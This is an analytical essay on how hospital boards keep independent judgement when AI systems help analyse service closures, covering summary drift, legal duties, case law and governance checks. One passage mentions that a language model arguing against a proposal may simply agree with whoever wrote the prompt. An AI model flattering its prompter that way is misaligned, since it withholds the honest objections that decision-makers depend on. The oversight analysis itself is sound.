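A board member's knowledge of a proposal depends largely on how other people and AI systems handled the analysis before it reached her. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes forming a judgement from authorising it. Analysts, managers and AI systems may all help to form the judgement, but only the board can authorise the decision. Important assumptions, doubts and disagreements can drop out as the analysis is summarised and redrafted for the board. Hill calls this loss qualification attrition. It leaves a formation–authorisation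 gap, the difference between what the board would need to know to justify its decision and what it can see, understand and challenge.

An analyst might write that centralising births is the best option if at least six of the ten midwives move and the hill road stays open, and that confidence is moderate. A language model's summary keeps the condition about midwives but drops the one about the road. A manager then writes in a briefing that centralising is best "subject to staffing", and the board paper states that, according to the analysis, centralisation is the best option. Each cut is reasonable, but the final claim is much stronger than the analyst's. If each of four rewrites kept 80% of the caveats, only about 41% would reach the board.

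One page can state the two conditions that matter even when a 120-page report buries them, so shortening isn't in itself the problem. As Hill acknowledges, the problem can also occur without AI, since managers have always summarised other people's work. Language models may make it worse because they produce more intermediate documents, faster, and the documents look finished.

Hill predicts that restoring the missing grounds to decision-makers, while preserving their power to intervene, would improve accountability more than adding another approval. This is plausible but untested. Researchers could test part of the theory by giving two groups of executives the same analysis, with the caveats removed for one group, and comparing their decisions. Hill accepts that if the gap explains nothing beyond the quality of the analysis and how sensibly people rely on it, the theory is only a useful synthesis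 of earlier work.

A board can also lose control of a decision when someone else chooses the question and the options. Anyone who asks "Which site should provide all births?" has already assumed that one site should. All three options in the English emergency care plan were forms of centralisation. That didn't require AI, but a planner who asks a language model for a shortlist may narrow the choice without noticing.

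Suppose a hospital board's members would rate keeping a maternity unit at 5 out of 10, centralising it at 6, and running a smaller midwife-led unit on the same site at 8. If the shortlist leaves out the midwife-led unit, a careful board will choose to centralise. The vote itself is not a mistake, because rejecting the proposal would mean keeping the current unit, which the members rate lower. To protect against this, the board has to approve the question and the list of options before anyone analyses them. Even that approval may be a formality, because Hill warns that executives who have already made up their minds can use such routines to make the decision look considered.

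### One person, a board or an outside reviewer

None of the studies discussed here compares the three kinds of approval on the same closure, so the comparison rests on reasoning and a few cases. Approval by one person is quick and makes it clear who decided. But it depends on that person's attention and motives, and most of the experiments with discouraging results tested people working alone.

A board has more chances than one person to notice a mistake. If each of nine members had an independent 20% chance of spotting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. But their chances aren't independent if they all read the same paper, and nine readers may do no better than one if the mistake isn't visible in it. Someone also has to follow up any doubt, and in Tromsø nobody finished doing so before publication.

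Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes first-degree overseers, such as board members, who take part in a decision and can change it, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards and can only correct it. Later review works well for a system that makes thousands of decisions, because the reviewer can prevent the next mistake, but it works badly for a closure because the staff may already have left. An outside reviewer therefore needs to see the analysis before the vote, as NHS England's regional teams do when they review a business case before consultation.

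The cases in Tromsø, Newfoundland and the American veterans' contracts can't show whether insiders or outsiders catch more errors. Outsiders found the errors in all three, but the cases became public because insiders had missed something. When a finance officer quietly corrects a forecast, no newspaper reports it. Outsiders are also less likely to know about the road.

A hospital can use more than one kind of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend that some people check individual outputs, others monitor the system's performance over time, and others enforce the rules. They stress that somebody has to assign each task explicitly. Otherwise the board may assume the reviewer checked the travel times, while the reviewer assumes the ambulance service did.

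### Replies to Green

Several of Green's critics accept much of his evidence but think it calls for better oversight. Sterz and colleagues note that people have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and that design can help. In one method, a system gives a set of possible answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting the person choose from every possible answer. Unlike a vote on a closure, these tasks have right answers.

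In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that policymakers often add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses without considering whether the two will work well together. They propose that the law regulate the person and the algorithm together, starting with the person's role. For a board, this could mean deciding whether members should check the birth forecast or only weigh its consequences. If they only weigh its consequences, somebody else has to check the forecast.

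Laux compares the people who oversee AI to public officials in a democracy. Democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, but they rely on limited terms, courts and published reasons instead of abolishing the offices. He would apply similar safeguards to overseers, such as written justification, collective decisions and transparency. The comparison is a persuasive reason not to give up on human oversight, but it doesn't show that these safeguards would catch a wrong travel time.

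Green thinks better design may bring some improvement, for example by training people or asking for their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. But he gives three reasons to doubt that this will be enough.

He argues that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those same people to check the algorithms' predictions. This is a serious problem when the person has no information that the algorithm lacks. But an ambulance driver can know that a road is shut without being better than the algorithm at predicting journey times.

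Green also thinks that policymakers want both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion, which conflict. A board considering a closure can partly avoid this conflict by using a forecast for the facts and deciding for itself how much weight to give each consideration.

His third doubt is that effective oversight would make it harder to object to an algorithm that is unjust even when it is accurate. This is a good argument about police surveillance, but a weak one against a birth forecast. It is stronger against a system that ranks hospitals for closure by cost, because carefully checking the costs could distract people from asking whether cost is the right criterion.

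Green would also keep people involved. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about the burden of proof. Green would not allow the algorithm until the agency has shown that oversight works, while his critics would put more effort into designing the oversight.

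Both positions have limits when applied to closures. Closure votes are too rare for a hospital to test whether its board oversees AI well, so Green's standard, taken literally, could permanently exclude AI forecasts. The board would still rely on some forecast, perhaps from a manager's spreadsheet, and that could also be wrong. But Gaube and colleagues still consider the conditions for effective oversight poorly understood, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. A hospital can reasonably use the forecast and improve how its board examines it, but it shouldn't tell residents that the board's approval makes the forecast reliable.

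## What does the law require of the people who decide?

When a public body closes a maternity unit, the law mostly governs how it reached the decision, including what it looked into, whom it consulted and what it told them. The body doesn't have to prove in court that its forecast was right. Newer laws on AI and personal data add rules about machines, but they mainly protect individuals from decisions about themselves, such as a refused loan. The older rules matter more for a closure because it is a decision about a whole district.

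### Why the AI rules mostly miss closures

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. A hospital closure normally falls outside this right because people vote on it, so it isn't solely automated, and because it isn't a decision about any particular patient, even if a patient has to travel 40 minutes further as a result. The hospital still has to follow the ordinary data-protection rules if it trains a forecasting model on identifiable patient records.

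Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate more significant decisions, provided people can contest the result and have a person intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. It also treats a decision as solely automated when there is no "meaningful human involvement", which might include decisions by an official who approves everything. But these rules, like the GDPR's, cover decisions about individuals.

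The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. The list includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. As adopted in 2024, it also includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether individuals are eligible for healthcare and other essential services, and systems that triage emergency patients or dispatch ambulances. It doesn't mention forecasting births or ranking hospitals for closure.

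The entry on essential services doesn't seem to cover closures, because it is about the eligibility of individuals. A lawyer could argue that it does, since it mentions systems used to "reduce" or "revoke" a service, but this reading seems strained. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and these may affect the answer. For now, a system that picks midwives for redundancy would probably be high-risk, but the system that recommended closing their unit probably would not.

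Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the provider must help them stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A hospital in the EU that buys a high-risk system today therefore can't yet rely on Article 14, and the Act doesn't govern the English NHS.

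### What English public law asks

In England, people who object to a closure can ask for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The judge doesn't decide whether the closure was a good idea. The public body has several long-established duties, which apply whether the analysis came from a consultant, a spreadsheet or an AI system.

One legal duty of decision-makers, known as the Tameside duty after a 1977 case, is to make reasonable enquiries. The court considers whether the decision-maker asked the right question and took reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

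The Gunning rules, named after a 1985 case about school closures in London, govern how public bodies consult. A body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must explain its reasons fully enough for people to respond intelligently, give them enough time to do so, and conscientiously take their responses into account.

A public body also can't surrender its discretion by simply adopting somebody else's decision. Finally, the Equality Act 2010 requires it to have due regard to the effects on people with protected characteristics, such as age, disability and pregnancy. Poverty and living in a remote village aren't protected characteristics, though NHS commissioners have a separate duty to consider inequalities in access to care. A travel-time model that gives only an average would be poor evidence that a board had considered either issue.

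### Dorset: an incomplete analysis that was lawful

In September 2017 the NHS commissioner for Dorset, a largely rural county with three acute hospitals, decided to concentrate major emergency care at Bournemouth. Poole Hospital would lose its emergency department and its maternity unit, where more than 4,500 babies were born each year. The commissioner faced a shortfall of £158 million a year by 2020/21. It had considered 65 options for the hospitals and consulted the public on two.

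Anna Hinsull, who lived near Poole and had 19 health conditions, asked the High Court to quash the decision. She argued that the commissioner had ignored whether there would be enough social care staff, had not properly investigated whether community services could replace hospital beds, and had failed NHS England's test for closing beds. She also said it had not adequately considered longer emergency journeys and had misled people in the consultation. The judge, Silber (2018), rejected all five arguments in *Hinsull, R (On the Application Of) v NHS Dorset Clinical Commissioning Group*. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, for reasons given by Simler (2019) in *Hinsull v NHS Dorset Clinical Commissioning Group*.

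NHS England introduced the bed test in April 2017. A commissioner could pass it by showing, for example, that enough alternative care would be in place, with the staff to deliver it. The Dorset commissioner said the test came too late to apply to its plan. Silber held that it did apply, but that NHS England was the judge of whether a commissioner had passed. NHS England had said it was satisfied, in a letter that also claimed, wrongly in Silber's view, that the test did not formally apply. In *All's fair*, the solicitor Michael Imperato doubts that NHS England should be the only judge, pointing out that the test is about what the commissioner can demonstrate. However, the Court of Appeal later endorsed Silber's approach in a case about a hospital in Oxfordshire.

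The evidence on staffing had an obvious gap because the commissioner's workforce model left out social care. Silber accepted this. The commissioner had no duty to produce calculations, the figures would have been hard to get, and the board had been told that staff might not be available. A missing input doesn't make a decision unlawful if the board knows about it and has a defensible reason to go ahead.

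The dispute about travel centred on an ambulance study. The regional ambulance service examined all 21,944 cases in which it had taken a Dorset patient to hospital between January and April 2017, and worked out which journeys would become longer. It then selected the 696 most seriously ill adults among those with longer journeys. There wasn't time to review all of them, so a paramedic reviewed a random sample of 150 and flagged 27 for whom the longer journey might add clinical risk. Applying that proportion to all 696 gives about 125 adults (27 ÷ 150 × 696). With three maternity cases and four children, the total was 132.

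Silber thought that 132 cases, or 0.6%, showed a minimal risk, and wrote that if 0.6% did not, it was hard to know what percentage would. But the percentage depends on which patients are included in the total.

| Group | Cases with possible added risk | Cases in the group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambulance cases | 132 | 21,944 | 0.6% |
| Patients with a longer journey | 132 | 3,399 | 3.9% |
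| Seriously ill adults with a longer journey | 125 | 696 | 18% |

The sample was also small. With 27 of 150 flagged, the true number of adults could plausibly have been between about 90 and 170.

A group of experts met on 31 August 2017 to review the flagged cases, but without the patients' hospital notes they could not say how much harm the longer journeys would cause. The next day the commissioner published a business case describing the clinical risk as minimal. Silber reasoned that a full review could only have reduced the number of cases. That may be true, but a review could also have shown how great the risk was in each case, which nobody knew.

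Simler accepted that around 400 patients a year might be at greater risk, that nobody had quantified that risk, and that it must have included possible serious harm or death. In her view, the commissioner could still call the overall risk minimal because the greater risk affected so few patients.

The commissioner had also estimated that its plan could save 60 lives a year. The longer journeys would cancel that out only if they raised the risk of death among those 400 patients by an average of 15 percentage points, which seems unlikely when the longest added journey was 23 minutes. A rise of two points would mean eight deaths a year. So the plan may well have saved lives overall, but the commissioner never made this comparison. Hinsull's lawyers argued that no evidence supported the figure of 60, but Silber refused to let them rely on this argument because they had raised it late. Simler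 thought he should have allowed it, but that it would not have changed the result.

The commissioner won mainly because judges give such bodies broad discretion over both the decision and how far to investigate. Simler wrote that the commissioner had to take reasonable steps but had "no obligation to leave no stone unturned". This restraint makes sense because opponents can always think of another study, Dorset's services were under severe pressure, and a judge is badly placed to choose between hospitals. Silber also relied on the fact that no local council had referred the plan to the Secretary of State, though it had been referred by the time of the appeal.

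A common problem for claimants here, according to Imperato, is the mass of analysis compiled by the decision-maker. AI makes this analysis cheaper to produce, so a commissioner could probably look more thorough in court without having learned any more about the roads.

### Leeds: the scores nobody could see

Five years before the Dorset ruling, the NHS lost a case about children's heart surgery. A joint committee of commissioners wanted to reduce the number of centres in England from 11 to seven. An expert panel chaired by Sir Ian Kennedy visited each centre and scored it from 1 to 5 on a series of questions, and the review's project team then weighted the scores. Newcastle scored 425 in total and Leeds 401. The committee published the totals and the panel's written report but not the sub-scores (the marks for each question). In July 2012 it chose an option that kept surgery at Newcastle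 and ended it at Leeds.

Leeds had asked for its sub-scores during the consultation, and the committee had refused. Supporters of the Leeds unit set up a company to challenge the decision. In *Save our Surgery Limited v Joint Committee of Primary Care Trusts*, Davies (2013) ruled that withholding the sub-scores made the consultation unfair, but she didn't decide which hospital was better.

The scores mattered because the choice was close. The committee judged the quality of each option on three criteria, and the Newcastle and Leeds options each got eight points in total before weighting. The Newcastle option ranked higher on quality only because the criterion based on the panel's scores carried the most weight.

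With the sub-scores, Leeds could have focused its arguments on the marks that might change the result. For example, it got 3 out of 5 on a staffing question with a multiplier of 16, so a 4 would have added 16 points, although Newcastle also got a 3. Leeds was also 14 points behind Newcastle on facilities. Getting the 4 and matching Newcastle on facilities would have closed the 24-point gap. The panel might have rejected both arguments, but Leeds had no chance to make them.

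The committee hadn't looked at the sub-scores either. Kennedy had advised members that questioning the sub-scores would take them outside their expertise. The worry was reasonable, because a committee that re-marks specialists' work may make it worse. But Davies held that members should have considered the sub-scores because so much depended on them, and could have asked the panel to explain anything they didn't understand.

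In Dorset, by contrast, the ambulance service published its report before the decision, so opponents could see how it had arrived at 132 cases and challenge each step. A court will tolerate a fairly weak analysis if people can examine it, but may reject even a careful one when a decisive part is secret.

### Would a commissioner have to disclose an AI score?

None of these cases involved AI, so this example is inference, not settled law. Suppose a commissioner uses an AI system to score 12 maternity units for quality, publishes only the totals, and closes the unit that comes last. If that unit's hospital asks for the scores behind its total and the commissioner refuses, the facts would be very close to those in Leeds. The commissioner would probably lose in court if the score had decided the outcome. It couldn't argue that the board saw only the totals, because Davies held that choosing not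 to look at information doesn't justify withholding it.

The hospital might also want the model itself. Davies discussed a 2008 case in which the drug company Eisai challenged NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE had used a spreadsheet-like economic model but gave Eisai a version that the company could only partly run. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required a fully working version, because Eisai couldn't test the model's reliability without it. A possible delay of two or three months was not a good enough reason to refuse. By the same reasoning, a hospital could ask to rerun a birth forecast with the new housing estate included.

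A commissioner might distinguish an AI score on several grounds. Davies's principles make an exception for confidential information, and a vendor may claim that its model is a trade secret. A court might also find that the score played only a small part in the decision. In another case she discussed, airlines lost a challenge over evidence they hadn't seen, partly because they had been content to let the regulator finish its work without them. Residents who want to see an AI analysis should therefore ask for it in writing during the consultation. But they won't know to ask if the consultation document calls it "planning team projections". Freedom-of-information law may give them another way to get it, as it did for the chat logs in Tromsø.

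A score from a language model may have no sub-scores to disclose. If a planner asks the model to rate a unit out of 100 and it answers 62, it can produce an explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe how it arrived at 62. The commissioner might then be unable to give the reasons that the Gunning rules require, so it would be safest not to let such a score determine any decision.

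The other duties probably extend to AI in similar ways. After Dorset, a board that relies on a forecast without checking every road has probably still made reasonable enquiries. Its position is weaker if nobody looked into a resident's report that the hill road closes every winter. Commissioners in both cases paid research firms to analyse the responses, and neither judge objected, so summarising them is acceptable in principle. But if a language model's summary left out the road, the resident could argue that the board had not conscientiously considered the response.

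A board can also use an AI recommendation as evidence, but it should still judge the proposal itself. In Dorset the commissioner could defer to NHS England because NHS England had set the bed test and was responsible for applying it. An AI system has no such legal role. If the minutes record only that the system recommended closure and the board agreed, opponents could argue that the board had surrendered its discretion.

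### The United States, Canada and private owners

American federal agencies must assess the effects of "high-impact" AI, meaning uses that affect people's rights or safety. Closing an emergency department can affect safety, so this definition may fit closures better than the EU's list does. The requirement could apply to the Department of Veterans Affairs but not to MaineHealth, which isn't a federal agency. Agencies must examine a system's data, costs and effects on civil rights and obtain an independent review. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, criticises the rules for not requiring agencies to consider whether they should use the system at all. She proposes that they settle this first, partly by considering how far the decision at hand depends on values, and then ask the public to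 comment.

Americans have had more success in court when a system affected them individually. Hoffmann cites a successful class action over Tennessee's computerised system for deciding who qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants in a case against UnitedHealth to disclose the error rates of an AI program that the insurer allegedly used to deny care. The patients estimated the error rate at 90%, the share of appealed denials that were reversed. That probably overstates the rate for all denials, since people are more likely to appeal the wrong ones. When a nearby maternity unit closes, residents have no individual denial to appeal.

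Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assign each system to one of four impact levels, and a person must make the final decision at the top two. But the directive concerns decisions about particular clients, and the provinces run most healthcare, so it would not have applied to Newfoundland and Labrador's workforce plan with the false citations.

Private owners have even fewer duties. HCA Healthcare, a Nashville company, planned to close the trauma centre at its Regional Medical Center in San Jose, California, and county officials asked the state to stop the closure. The state health department replied that it could not make a hospital provide "supplemental" services, which include emergency and maternity care, according to *State won't interfere with HCA California hospital service cuts, closures* in Becker's Hospital Review. The law required the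 company only to give notice.

HCA said the closure would affect less than 2% of the hospital's patients. The county found that the trauma centre treated about 2,450 people a year, a quarter of all trauma cases in the county. Both figures could be correct, because they are shares of different totals. An English commissioner that published only the first figure would risk a challenge to its consultation. If a company in HCA's position used an AI ranking to choose which service to close, California's notice rule would give residents no right to see the ranking.

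## Which governance practices preserve independent judgement?

The law seldom requires the analysis behind a closure to be correct, so an organisation that wants its board to judge a closure independently needs its own rules. Most of the rules below cost little and address a documented failure, but researchers have tested only a few.

### Before the work starts

The earliest rule is to decide whether to use AI for a question at all. Without it, a planner may ask a language model to compare sites simply because the program is already on the computer. An article from the Petrie-Flom Center reports that AI use at the US Food and Drug Administration grew by 148% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. Its author, Diane Hoffmann, objects that impact assessments take this use for granted, and sets out five things an agency should examine first:

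1. who could be harmed, and which of their rights are at stake;
2. what kind of decision it is, including how far it depends on values;
3. what the technology can do, and how it tends to fail;
4. what people will still decide;
5. which laws apply.

A planning team should go through the list once for each task in a closure, because the answers differ. A birth forecast is mostly factual, and an analyst can check it against past years. Sorting 4,000 consultation responses is riskier because AI may miss a resident's remark about a flooded bridge, but a person can read a sample to check. A recommendation to close the unit depends so heavily on values that the team should probably not use AI to make it.

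Hoffmann's framework is an untested proposal, and an agency keen on a system could fill in the five headings as easily as it fills in an impact assessment. The four impact levels that Canada's federal departments assign to their systems seem open to her criticism too, since they mainly determine how much control a system needs. A planning team can make the exercise harder to fake by writing down in advance what would rule AI out. For example, it might decide to use a spreadsheet if nobody at the hospital can rerun the AI forecast with a corrected road map.

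PwC more readily assumed that AI would be used. After investigating the fabricated sources in Tromsø's school plan, it suggested that the municipality could use generative AI to draft case papers, and older kinds of machine learning for impact studies and financial restructuring. This suggestion is defensible if the municipality also adopts the checks PwC recommends, but drafting a case paper with AI is close to what went wrong with the school plan.

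The hospital also has to write its rules into consultants' contracts, because a policy for its own staff doesn't bind an outside firm. CTV News reports that Deloitte's health workforce plan was the second major government report in Newfoundland and Labrador found to contain false citations. The first, on education, had at least 15. The premier's office then promised strict review and human verification of any AI use "within government", which may not cover consultants.

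A contract could require the firm to say which AI systems it used and for which passages or calculations, supply the relevant page of every source, keep its prompts, and hand over any forecasting model in a form the hospital can run. The hospital could hold back a tenth of the fee until it has checked the references. Firms will charge for the extra work, and some will call their models trade secrets, so the hospital has to raise these terms before it signs. If Deloitte had disclosed on delivery that AI had helped with its citations, the health department would have known to check them.

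### While the team is writing

Labels on AI-generated content show readers which passages need more suspicion. Tromsø's AI policy required them only for text and images that no person had assessed, so anyone who skimmed a paragraph could leave the label off. PwC recommends labelling AI-generated content in general, and defining what counts as checking it and who must do it. A useful label would state, for example, that a language model drafted the paragraph from two named reports and that a named analyst compared it with both. If every page carries the same vague notice, readers will probably stop noticing it. None of the experiments described so far tested whether labels make people check more.

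The organisation should also keep prompts and logs, which it can do only if staff use accounts it controls. Tromsø had decided it wasn't ready for the paid version of Microsoft's Copilot, yet it sometimes paid for employees' individual ChatGPT accounts. PwC recommends that staff use only approved systems. PwC also found that the project group had no guidelines on archiving, although Norwegian law requires municipalities to keep even internal preparatory documents that matter to a case. Storage costs almost nothing. The bigger risk is that a slow or poor approved tool will drive staff back to their private accounts, where nobody keeps the prompts and logs.

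Logs can show whether a model or the planning team proposed an option first. If a planner's log shows that in March a model proposed closing a unit, and the unit first appears in the drafts in April, the board should know that before it treats the proposal as the team's own.

The most valuable rule at this stage may be to make one person responsible for checking every source and give them the authority to stop publication. Nobody in Tromsø's working group had that job. PwC recommends a real review of text and references before a case goes to consultation or to politicians.

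The rarer the errors, the larger the sample a checker needs. Seven of the 18 entries in Tromsø's reference list were fabricated, so a random sample of five would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. If a consultant's report has 400 references and four are false, a random sample of 20 has only a 19% chance of including one, and the checker would need to sample about 210 to reach 95%. Ten minutes should be enough to find a cited work and read the passage that supposedly supports the claim. At that rate, checking all 400 would take about 67 hours, a small expense compared with the price of a plan like Deloitte's.

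The measures in a risk register also need owners. The Tromsø group planned to address the risk of running short of time by keeping to the schedule and holding frequent meetings, among other measures, but it made nobody responsible for them and set no deadlines. PwC recommends giving each measure a responsible person, a date and a current status, and reporting on the measures at fixed times.

Finally, someone outside the project should argue against the preferred option. People who have spent a year on a plan to centralise births are unlikely to notice that it depends on six midwives moving. The opponent needs the data, access to the analyst and a few days, and should look for the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation, such as a higher weight on access or fewer midwives. A language model can help list objections, but it shouldn't replace the human opponent, because it may agree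 with whoever wrote the prompt.

Assigning someone to argue against a proposal can become a formality. Colleagues may discount an objection from someone whose job is to object, and a board that has already decided can cite the exercise as proof of open-mindedness. The board could reduce this risk by choosing the objector itself and requiring a written answer to the strongest objection.

### At the decision

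A guaranteed reading time prevents a rushed weekend review like the one in Tromsø. The board could require that members get the final papers ten working days before the vote, and postpone the vote if the papers are late. More time doesn't replace the source check, but it lets a member phone the ambulance service about the hill road. If a unit is already unsafe, ten days may be too long. The board could then suspend the service until a fixed date and hold a full vote before then, so that a temporary closure doesn't become permanent by default.

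The organisation should publish the data, the weights and any dissent along with the proposal. PwC says that Tromsø's next school plan must explain how it weighs the council's principles. Dissent should be included because a unanimous recommendation is different evidence from a five-to-four vote. Publishing the weights also invites lobbying over them, which can take weeks.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing the algorithmic tools they use. According to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, central government departments must use it, while other public bodies are only encouraged to. The examples in the UK Government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* are a system that scores people's eligibility for benefits and a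 chatbot on a council's website. A birth forecast that leads to a closure also affects the public but resembles neither example, so a hospital shouldn't assume that someone else will require a record, though it can publish one voluntarily.

It is unclear how much good the records do. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) says officials planned to assess whether existing records achieved their purpose. The service's *Working in the open* says officials analysed the effect on public understanding and trust in March 2026, but it mentions only "insights" and gives no result. Trust is also an odd measure of success, because a good record of a bad forecast should reduce it.

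The board needs its own record of what the AI advised and why members agreed or disagreed, because a description of the tool doesn't show what it recommended in a particular case. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) calls for meaningful human control "at the right stages". A summary by the law firm DWF, *UK Government launches new AI Playbook*, says this principle stresses human intervention in high-risk decisions. For a closure, the right stages include the shortlist, so the record should begin there and name any option dropped because of an AI output.

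The board should record its reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it, so that agreement isn't the easier choice. An entry could be short: "The model forecast 95 births in 2035. We accepted this after the builder confirmed the housing timetable. The model also recommended centralising. We disagreed, because we give more weight to winter journeys." This takes perhaps an hour of a meeting. Members could still invent a reason afterwards, so the record is more useful if each member also wrote down a view before the discussion.

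### After the closure: the figures from Nashoba Valley

A board should name its measures before a closure, because if it chooses them afterwards it can pick the ones that look good. Each measure should have a starting value and a trigger, meaning a value at which somebody has to act.

Nashoba Valley Medical Center in Ayer, Massachusetts, closed on 31 August 2024 after its owner, Steward Health Care, went bankrupt. The closure shows what to track. Boston 25 News' *Steward Health Care closures leads to longer ambulance trips, increased ER visits* gives monthly state data for two hospitals where Ayer's ambulances now go, one in Leominster and Emerson Hospital in Concord. The table averages the monthly figures.

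| Measure | Leominster | Emerson |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ambulance trips from Ayer, January–August 2024 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Share of ambulance trips from Ayer, September 2024–December 2025 | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Change in emergency department visits on a year earlier, January–August 2025 | +10.3% | +16.9% |
| Change in emergency department visits on a year earlier, September–December 2025 | +0.3% | +17.6% |

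The size of the rise at Leominster depends on where the before and after periods are divided. Boston 25 News compared calendar years and found a rise from 2.8% to 7.5%, but the last four months of 2024 came after the closure. Dividing the months at the closure gives a tenfold rise.

It is also unclear what total these percentages refer to. Ayer's fire chief, Tim Johnston, said 80% of the town's ambulance runs used to go to Nashoba. If the figures were shares of Ayer's runs, the two hospitals together would now receive only about one in eight of them, and most of the displaced patients would be unaccounted for. They are more likely shares of all ambulance trips to each hospital. A board that sets a trigger has to define the total as well as the count.

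The visit figures for September 2025 are compared with September 2024, which was already after the closure. Leominster's change of almost zero therefore suggests that the extra patients were still coming. At Emerson, visits rose by a further 17.6%, which the original displacement of patients by the closure can't easily explain. Patients may have changed their habits slowly, or something else may have been increasing demand. Figures from a similar hospital far from Ayer would help to distinguish between these explanations.

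Johnston said a call used to take about an hour and now takes one to two. A crew that answers six calls a day at an hour and a half each is busy for nine hours instead of six, and is outside its own district for much of that time. The next patient's wait may therefore be the most important figure to track, and hospital data won't include it.

The state's public health commissioner, Robbie Goldstein, was more reassuring about the hospitals. The number of patients who left emergency departments without being seen had not risen, and he saw no significant increase in admissions. These are sensible measures of crowding, but they leave out people who stayed at home because the journey was too long, and they don't measure deaths or slower recoveries. He accepted that the closure had worsened the ambulance services' problems. The state gave eight communities $2 million in the first year and approved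 another $5 million for 13 communities this year. Ayer spent part of its money on a paramedic car.

The period before a closure can be a poor baseline. Goldstein said that hospitals were already full and short of staff while Steward was collapsing, so a comparison with the summer of 2024 may make the closure look less harmful than it was. A board should use at least a full year of data from before the first rumours as its baseline.

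Triggers also have to allow for chance. If a board tracks ten measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, it can expect about six false alarms a year. If it acts only when the same measure is over the limit for two months running, it can expect about one every three or four years, assuming the months are independent. Waiting for the second month delays action, which may be too risky for a measure such as births on the way to hospital.

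Each trigger needs an action and someone responsible for it. "If calls average more than 90 minutes for two months, the commissioner pays for a second crew" is enforceable, unlike "We will review the impact." Fully reversing a closure is rarely realistic once the staff have left, so a board that wants to keep that option has to pay for it, for example by keeping the rooms and equipment for a year. If it won't pay, it should tell residents that the closure is permanent.

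### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. An analyst takes an old board paper and adds about ten errors of different kinds, such as a fabricated source, a genuine source that contradicts the text, a closed road modelled as open, or a total that doesn't add up. The reviewers get the usual time. Somebody else keeps the list of errors and counts how many the reviewers find and how many correct statements they wrongly reject. Staff should know that these tests happen, and nobody should plant an error in a paper that could reach the public.

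A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer finds seven of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 28 of 40, the range narrows to about 53% to 83%. Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the reviewer finds seven of ten planted errors and 14 real ones, the paper probably had about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), of which about six remain. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and a missing option is much harder to find than an arithmetic error.

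The best support for these tests comes from experiments that gave doctors deliberately wrong advice. It misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's experiment, and their training certificates wouldn't have revealed this weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?* grades such findings as a "signal", its label for single studies or designs that leave other explanations open. It recommends measuring how clinicians perform both with and without AI. The experiments show that planted errors can expose a weakness, but not that reviewers improve after being tested.

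Override rates are easy to collect, but a low rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is exercising independent judgement. Suppose a language model sorts 1,000 consultation responses and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects exactly those 50 has an override rate of 5%. A reviewer who rejects every twentieth answer without reading it has the same rate but catches only two or three of the errors. If the model had made only five errors, a perfect reviewer would have a rate of 0.5% and would look like someone who approves answers without checking them. To interpret the rate, the organisation also needs to know how often the model was wrong and which outputs the reviewer changed. It can find out both by having a second person independently judge a sample of the outputs.

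### Whether people lose the skill

Reviewers may also get worse at their work if AI does most of it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) explains that four Polish centres introduced a system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. Budzyń's team compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all of them done without AI.

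Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed. The researchers adjusted for several differences but, as Zhou points out, didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

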